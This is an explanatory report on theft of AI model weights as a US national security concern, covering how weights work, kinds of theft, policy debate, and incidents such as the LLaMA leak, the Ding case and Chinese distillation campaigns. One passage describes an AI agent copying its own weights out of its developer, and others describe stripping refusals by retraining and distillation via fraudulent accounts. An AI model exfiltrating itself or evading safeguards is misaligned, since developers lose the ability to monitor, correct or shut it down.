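# Theft of AI model weights as a national security concern, and how governments engage developers on security

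## What model weights are and what it means to steal them

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model can do. Developers, the companies that train these models, store the weights as files on servers. Anyone who copies the files of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) can run it on other machines without the developer's consent or usage limits. Developers have always had a commercial reason to prevent this. In recent years, officials and researchers, most visibly in the United States, have come to treat such theft as a national security concern too.

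### How training produces weights and how a model uses them

Large language models and most other general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products along with one further learned number, the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the unit passes on

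f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

to the next layer. A weight is therefore the strength of one connection in the network. In ordinary usage the word "weights" covers the biases as well. The architecture is the plan of the network: how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. It fixes where the numbers go and leaves their values open.

Training sets the values of the weights, which start out random, so the model's first outputs are noise. The training software feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error. It moves each weight a small step in the better direction, then repeats the process with the next passage. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), this first stage, called pre-training,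 uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using selected examples and rewards for good answers. Developers also use post-training to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Because those refusals depend on the weight values, someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with more training.

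Inference is the use of the finished model. Software loads the weights into the memory of one or more chips, converts the user's text into numbers, and passes them through the layers to produce the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights normally stay the same throughout, and the computer doesn't need the training data or the training code. When somebody uses a commercial chatbot, inference happens on machines that the developer controls, so the user receives text without receiving the weight files.

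A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours.

### Why the weights are the part worth stealing

Much of the case for guarding weights ahead of a developer's other secrets comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts. Its first reason is that weights combine the computing power, data and training methods that are hard to get. A rival without the weights would have to assemble all of these to build an equivalent model. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

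To run stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference. The thief may be able to recover the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND cited an estimate that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks drew the same contrast in an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies. They wrote that if weights reached China, it would be less like stealing a blueprint than stealing a finished product (*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

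That comparison slightly overstates what the thief gains. Customers usually buy a system in which the developer has surrounded the model with an interface, content filters and software that lets it search the web or operate other programs. The thief doesn't want the filters but has to rebuild the rest. Inference also takes more computing power per question than it did when RAND wrote, because many current models work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Someone with a few suitable servers could ask a stolen model anything, but would need a great many chips to run thousands of copies at once or serve a large public. This would be much less of an obstacle for a state with its own data centres than for a criminal group.

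RAND's second reason is that weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. An architecture is a small enough amount of information to send over a network or memorize, and many people need to know it, from researchers looking for improvements to engineers making the model run faster. Source code and algorithmic ideas have much the same weakness, since researchers need to know the methods they work on. Training data is bulky (RAND repeated a rumour of more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4), but developers often scrape it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it.

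Most people who work with a model only need to send it inputs and see its outputs, and few need to read the weight files in full, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that answers queries but does not permit bulk copying. The size of the files also helps, because a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice or block than an email with a page of equations.

Other secrets matter too, and RAND left them out of its study only to limit its scope. A stolen training method would help a rival with every model it built afterwards, whereas stolen weights are a single model that newer ones will overtake. Research results can also be sensitive, and a thief could take them without taking any weights. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials feared China could steal American AI companies' unpublished work on the mathematics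 behind encryption.

### Five events that go by the name of theft

News reports and official letters describe AI as "stolen" in at least five situations. These situations differ in whether the weight files end up outside the developer's control and, if so, who put them there.

Weight theft in the strict sense is the unauthorised copying of the files. The thief may break in over a network, recruit an employee or get physical access to the hardware. The developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. The developer cannot switch off the stolen copy, correct faults in it or see how it is used, and the new holder can retrain it to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

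Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over competitors who do it without permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of doing so through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such a competitor needs its own model to train and ends up with an imitation of the teacher's behaviour. It never obtains the teacher's weights, so securing them more tightly does nothing to stop distillation. Developers can instead protect the public service by checking who opens accounts and detecting suspicious patterns of queries. Not every document distinguishes distillation from weight theft. RAND's definition of its subject includes "mimicry"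 of weights along with theft and copying.

Unauthorised use occurs when someone gains access to a model they have no right to use, through a stolen password or a contractor's credentials, and runs it on the developer's own machines. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a case of this kind at Anthropic. The intruders can do harm while they are connected, but the developer can trace them and cut them off, leaving them without a copy of the model.

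In a leak after limited sharing, the developer gives the weights to selected outsiders on conditions, and one recipient passes them on. Soon they are on the open internet. No one has broken in, but the loss is as permanent as after a theft, and more people have the files. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented weight theft up to December 2025. Both statements can be true if the early cases count as leaks rather than thefts.

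In the remaining case, the model copies its own weights out of the company. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which can operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent with access to its own weight files could in principle send them to an outside machine. Officials have begun to ask about this case separately. In the April letter, published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, Grassley and Banks asked the companies whether they would notify the government if a foreign actor copied their weights, and whether they would do so if one of their own models tried to. Questions that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) released in May also list the two incidents separately.

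Self-copying is easy to confuse with other misbehaviour by agents. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported on models that broke into outside organisations during security tests. A model can break into other systems while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

### Open and closed models

All this assumes that the developer wants to keep the weights private. A closed model is one whose weights the developer withholds. Outsiders may have no access to it at all, or they may use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Some developers also let customers adjust a closed model through an API without giving them the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. In an interview for CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are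 more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compared using a closed model to dealing with a helper under a company's control, and using an open one to taking the helper home.

"Open-weight" is narrower than "open source", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Most developers that publish weights withhold their training code and data, and some attach licence conditions. Only the weights matter for the question of theft.

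Once a model's weights are public, guarding any particular copy serves no purpose, so RAND excluded such models from its study. The developer cannot recall the weights, because even if websites take down their copies, people who have already downloaded the files keep them. The decision to publish is therefore the one that matters for security. Before publication, the weights of a future open model need the same protection as those of a closed one.

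Open models also put a rough limit on what a thief can gain. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. Stealing a closed model that is already on sale gives the thief roughly that lead. A model that a company uses or tests internally but has not announced may be further ahead, and so more valuable to steal.

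### The main parties

- Developers train the models and carry the first responsibility for protecting the weights. Grassley and Banks addressed their letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.
- Cloud providers rent out the data centres in which many developers train and run their models, so weights often sit on hardware that belongs to another company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both providers and developers.
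- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. It does so under voluntary agreements, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither companies nor other agencies have to act on its findings. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In the autumn of 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the record uses the older name.
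- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported, and VandeHei adds that it sometimes slows models before release.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security is the Commerce Department's export-control office, which administers the licences that companies need to send sensitive technology abroad. The department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic in June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.
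- Congressional committees write legislation and question both companies and agencies. Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has pressed the administration on how it reviews new models, in a letter that the senator's office announced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

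## Why governments treat weight theft as a national security matter

Protecting AI developers' secrets from foreign intelligence services has been official American policy since October 2024, when a National Security Memorandum made it a "top-tier intelligence priority". The next administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, named American leadership in AI as a strategic goal. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), which recounts this history, also points out that the government has made no clear commitment about how it would respond to a country that stole weights from a private company, so a foreign service might reasonably decide that the risk is acceptable.

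The arguments for this priority rest on different assumptions about who steals the weights and what the thief can do with them, and some of the arguments are stronger than others.

### A shortcut past the chip controls

The American lead in AI depends heavily on computing power. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and the US government restricts exports of the best chips to preserve that advantage. Someone who steals a trained model's weights gets the result of training without owning the chips it required, and customs controls can't stop the transfer of a file.

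Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that a thief could also modify the stolen model and build on it (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

Running a stolen model still takes chips. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes a partial workaround called "take and transfer", in which the thief uses the stolen model as a teacher and distils it into smaller models that run on less hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already distilled the reasoning ability of its own R1 model into smaller ones. A thief running the stolen model on its own machines would face no account limits or monitoring.

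Some analysts also argue that a stolen model could help its new owner build the next one. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that if China stole a system able to automate AI research, its energy supply and willingness to build at scale could tip the global balance of technological power. This is the weakest step in the argument, because automated research needs computing power to run many copies of the model and more to carry out the experiments they propose. Stealing the weights doesn't provide that hardware, so a country short of chips would get less from them than the developer does.

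### How far ahead the United States is

How much a thief gains also depends on how far behind it was. Analysts usually measure the American lead in months, by looking up when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on 16 benchmarks, including some that it does not publish. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports a figure for the lead from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also estimate how the gap changes when Chinese developers lose access to American chips or model outputs.

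| Estimate | What it covers | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models of each country since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's published scores | The same model | About 2 months |
| Sacks, in Axios | The two countries in general, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, many of them open-weight | 3 to 6 months, possibly growing to 9 |
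| ChinaTalk | Chinese models as things stand | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese models if they could not follow American work closely | 13 to 14 months |

The size of the American lead depends heavily on the choice of tests, as the two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro show. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, whereas CAISI committed to its list before it saw the results. Some other measures show a smaller lead still. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In July, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a coding comparison, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the lead as all but erased. But two models can score alike on one kind of task and far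 apart on another, and newer results suggest a larger lead. Tom's Hardware cites an index of many benchmarks on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

Most of the estimates put China six to nine months behind American models. A common objection is therefore that stealing weights would save China a year at most, since it will match today's American models by then anyway. How much that time matters depends on the pace of progress. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lag is more than a threefold difference in capability.

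### Using a model without its safeguards

A stolen model stripped of its filters and refusals keeps its full ability to do harm, and two governments have measured that ability for cyber attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the best American models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the results are a fair guide to what a thief would have.

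In one test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. The most capable models ran code of the attacker's choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Another test simulated a corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so a well-run company would be harder to break into.

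The evidence on biological weapons in these debates comes mostly from the developers. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its latest Claude model might help someone develop such weapons (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, 2025). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from June 2026, treats a sudden jump in biological capability within six to twelve months as plausible, and adds that it could be especially destabilising because detection and countermeasures take longer to scale up. On military use, The Cipher Brief points out that the Chinese armed forces already use American open models and would probably use stolen ones too.

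The danger depends heavily on who steals the weights. A state with a large intelligence service already has skilled hackers and can fund a weapons laboratory, so a stolen model would mainly help it work faster and on a larger scale. A criminal or terrorist group could gain abilities it never had, but it is much less likely to get past a developer's defences. The worst outcome might be that a state steals the weights and then fails to guard its copy, which could let such a group obtain them.

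### Models that outsiders don't know exist

Published estimates of the American lead compare models that outsiders can test, but developers usually have better models they haven't released. AI Frontiers explains that each major model spends months in internal use before release while the company tests and refines it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. Companies also have a commercial motive for delay, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer while competitors can't use it.

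A thief who waits for a model's release gets one that is already months old. Suppose a country trails released American models by seven months. If its agents steal a model three months before release, the country gets those capabilities ten months sooner than it otherwise would. Distillation can't substitute for theft before release, because outsiders can't query a model that has no public interface.

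Some internal models are also more dangerous than anything the company intends to sell. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds: versions without refusals for use in safety tests, models trained on hazardous material to find out the most harm they could do, and variants with extra cyber security skill for vetted customers. Anyone who stole one of these could skip the work of removing safeguards. The essay therefore argues that such models need stronger protection than the company's public flagship, although outsiders are less likely to ask about them because they are less well known.

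Toner told senators that Congress and the executive branch have little visibility into frontier AI development, and senators have since asked the companies about undisclosed models. As a result, according to The Cipher Brief, Chinese hackers who target internal models might know more about American capabilities than American security officials do, and those officials might first learn of a powerful model after it has been stolen.

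Encryption is a current example. In early December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), though American authorities described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign services may already be storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. A service that obtained such a discovery, or the model behind it, could start decrypting this traffic while its owners still believed it was secure. The theft would also eliminate what AI Frontiers calls an "adaptation buffer", the period before release when a developer can let defenders use a new model to find and fix weaknesses.

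This argument is hard to refute or quantify because nobody outside the companies can measure how far ahead their internal models are. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it was "quite possible" that Chinese developers also privately hold very good models, and that Americans would be foolish to assume otherwise. If he is right, China would gain less from a theft than the public comparisons suggest.

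### What theft does to the case for caution

A developer that spends longer testing a model, or fixes a fault before training the next one, gives its competitors a chance to catch up. In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and that if they slow down by more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. With a seven-month lead, democracies could take five months for safety measures and still be two months ahead. If a rival can steal each new model as soon as it exists, the lead is close to zero and leaves no time for those measures.

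Sacks starts from the same short lead but concludes instead that the United States should move faster. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks puts the country only six to nine months ahead and says, "So really, every month counts." On this view, a theft would only strengthen the case for speed.

Both positions overlook that a copier depends on whoever it copies. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves effort by riding in the leader's slipstream. The follower gains less if the leader slows down, so ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep more of its lead than people commonly assume. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation and espionage, and ask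 what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

A thief with little research capacity would catch up with each theft and then wait for the next, but one with good researchers and enough chips would keep developing the stolen model while the cautious developer was still testing. China has the researchers, so how much harder its thefts would make it for developers to stay cautious depends largely on its supply of chips.

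Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, raises a more basic doubt. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because fear of losing to China leads people to seize on selective and often misleading evidence of Chinese strength. If so, perfect security would not produce much caution either, because the lead people consider sufficient would keep growing.

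Security work also takes time. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules on its development computers, according to ynet's Hebrew-language report *חשש בארה"ב*. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, although one company's delay does not set the whole country back by that much.

### Why developers may spend too little

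Every developer wants to protect its weights, so it isn't obvious that governments need to pressure them to do so. Mitch and colleagues set out the case for leaving security to the companies. Theft would damage a developer's business and reputation, several developers have published security commitments, and many have the money and skilled staff to meet them. Arnold (2025), a political scientist who rejects this view in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, attributes it to AI companies, their lobbyists and policymakers who put innovation first. Its supporters would combine it with export controls and otherwise let American firms work without interference.

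The trouble is that a company weighs its own losses and not other people's. An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that security measures costing $500 million would cut the chance of theft in a given year from 10% to 2%, which is a fall of eight percentage points, and that a theft would cost the developer $3 billion. The expected saving to the developer is

0.08 × $3 billion = $240 million

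This is less than half the price of the measures, so the developer declines. Now suppose that the theft would also cost the public $20 billion, through cyber attacks, for instance, and the expense of facing a better-equipped rival. The expected saving to the developer and the public together is

0.08 × ($3 billion + $20 billion) = $1.84 billion

The country would get back more than three times what the security measures cost, but nobody pays for them. Economists call this a market failure. A government can correct it by paying part of the cost, requiring the measures, or making the developer liable for more of the damage.

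This result depends on the numbers used. The developer in the example would pay for the measures unprompted if a theft cost it more than $6.25 billion. That is under 1% of the $852 billion valuation that *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives for OpenAI in March 2026. The damage to a company from a real theft would depend on the thief. A foreign agency that used the model for spying would take hardly any customers, whereas a competitor that sold cheap access to it might take many. The measures also have to reduce the risk enough to justify their cost. If the same $500 million only cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the combined saving would be $230 million, and neither the company nor the government should spend the money.

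Gekker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defence against the most capable states, where each further layer of protection costs much more than the one before and most of the benefit goes to society. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. But the argument doesn't depend on trusting them, and others without that interest also make it.

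Competition makes the problem worse. Mitch and colleagues observe that a developer has reason to cut corners if it believes its competitors are doing so, and former employees of leading companies have said that a wish not to slow down led to a lax approach to safety and security. AI Frontiers adds that each company would rather leave others to repair flaws in the open-source software the whole industry uses, since everyone benefits from the repair. A company also can't make up for lost time after a break-in, because checking every hardware component and supplier takes years.

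Mitch and colleagues warn that strict government standards could shut small companies out of the market and slow down large ones, while Chinese competitors might face nothing similar. They conclude that whether governments intervene will probably depend on how dangerous policymakers expect AI to become, and experts disagree widely about that. Arnold compares the leading developers to private nuclear facilities. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of a threat to society from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". Anyone who agrees with LeCun would replace the $20 billion in the example with a figure close to zero, and would see almost no case for intervention.

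### Doubts about the value of stolen weights

Other critics accept that AI matters to national security but doubt that stolen weights would add much to what a rival can already get. The clearest reason for this doubt is that strong Chinese open-weight models already exist. Such models are widely used across the American economy, according to a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), and Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

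But the best American models did far better than Kimi K3 in both tests, so a stolen frontier model would still be a large step up from a free one for the most dangerous uses. That advantage won't last, because open models are catching up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI estimates they are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. AISI also warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, which guarding closed weights can delay but not prevent.

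Distillation may look easier and less risky than theft, since it needs only accounts and queries, and the developer whose model is copied may do no more than close the accounts. The House report finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In the April testimony, however, Toner called it unlikely that distillation was the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and described their scientists as "genuinely innovative". Toner also stressed that distillation can speed up some stages of development but cannot deliver a whole model. Distillation is also getting harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against it and that American developers now obscure the reasoning steps from which a student model could learn. If those measures work, they will make the weights a more attractive target.

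Stolen weights also lose value over time. With open models four months behind, a thief might have less than half a year before anyone could download an equally good model. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), by RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma, reaches a similar conclusion about attempts to contain AI in general. It finds that controls can become less effective even when policy stays the same, and that they may delay the spread of AI without permanently containing it. But a few months is enough for some purposes. An intelligence service can use the model to break into networks and keep its access long after the model is out of date, or generate training data for its own models. A thief who still has access to the developer's systems can also steal the next version.

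A shortage of chips limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. Pukar Hamal, the head of the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. Chips also determine how many copies of a stolen model a country can run. The shortage therefore makes the more sweeping fears less likely, such as a rival using stolen weights to automate its whole research effort or take over the world market. It does little to reduce the danger from hacking or weapons research, where specialists could do serious damage with a modest number of copies. Chinese developers have also rented computing power in other Asian countries, though the United States has recently tightened the rules on that.

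In the long run, a rival may gain more from a developer's unpublished methods, or algorithmic secrets, than from its weights. Toner told the committee that researchers often take these secrets from one employer to the next, sometimes across borders. A developer could therefore protect its weights perfectly and still lose most of its advantage. But a thief who has only the methods still needs chips, data and months to train a model, and export controls are meant to keep chips scarce. Toner takes algorithmic secrets seriously but still says experts broadly consider the weights the highest priority to protect.

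## What has been stolen, leaked or copied so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed weight theft up to December 2025, and no developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights since then. The closest case is an October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms, where intruders reached some customers' unfinished models. The better-known incidents are leaks of weights that a developer had already shared, thefts of other secrets, unauthorised use, and distillation.

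### The Meta and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights each, and offered the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link for the complete files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The source was probably one of the approved recipients, and there is no sign that anyone broke into Meta's systems. Meta soon stopped restricting access, and in July 2023 it published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2.

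The other early leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user put a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like the models of Mistral, a French developer. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file held a compressed copy of an older model, with each weight stored at lower precision. The copy still worked well, but the full-precision originals stayed private.

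Both models are now far less capable than models anyone can download for free. In each case, though, the public learned within days that the weights were circulating and whose they were.

### Secrets taken from OpenAI and Google

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer data. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, though nobody outside the company had a chance to check this.

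The best-documented theft from a frontier developer is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded it to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. The documents described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models, including its custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

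These documents would have helped someone build a data centre to train a model, but nobody could have run a model from them. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, to develop such systems. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to the indictment as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was promoting the company in China, Ding had an intern use Ding's Google badge to make it look as though Ding was at the office.

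In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out the economic espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that, during the months of copying, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The timing seems to have hurt the prosecution, because Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, months after the uploads ended.

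Ding's trade-secret convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, saying the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October the State Department went ahead with sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The court record establishes that an insider with business plans in China stole from Google, but not that the Chinese government directed the theft.

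### Use without a copy

In other incidents, outsiders could use private models on the developer's own machines. In 2025, a technical employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left an access key in code on the public site GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, including unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok and models apparently trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

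Anyone who found the key could have queried those models, though there is no public evidence that anyone did. The key would not have let them download the weights, but it could have let them distill the models before release.

In April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, on the day the company announced a limited test of it. The group belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members gather information about unreleased models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor doing evaluation work for Anthropic. They then used Mythos regularly, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

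According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own core systems. The group got answers from the model, but there is no sign that it got the weights. A person familiar with the group told Bloomberg that its members had not used Mythos for cyber security purposes. This is only slightly reassuring, because the model's hacking ability was a reason for restricting it, and a more hostile group could have used the same credentials.

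Criminals also make money from access alone. They steal a company's credentials for a commercial model and resell the use of it, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and total losses of up to $1 million at some victims, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Access is more convenient than weights for this business because the victim pays for the chips that run the model.

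### Distillation

The largest public figures are for distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

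Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with requests from unrelated customers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, so that a student model could learn to reason the same way. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in post-training. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

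Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post describes this evidence without reproducing it, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. But other developers made similar complaints. Just Security reports that, in the same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs.

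On 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent a memo to the heads of federal agencies accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, Kratsios named no Chinese models and accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. The administration promised to share intelligence with American companies, work with them on countermeasures and explore action against those responsible.

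Lawmakers have begun to call distillation "theft". A day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require assessments of distillation attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". A rule against sending weights abroad would therefore do little to prevent distillation.

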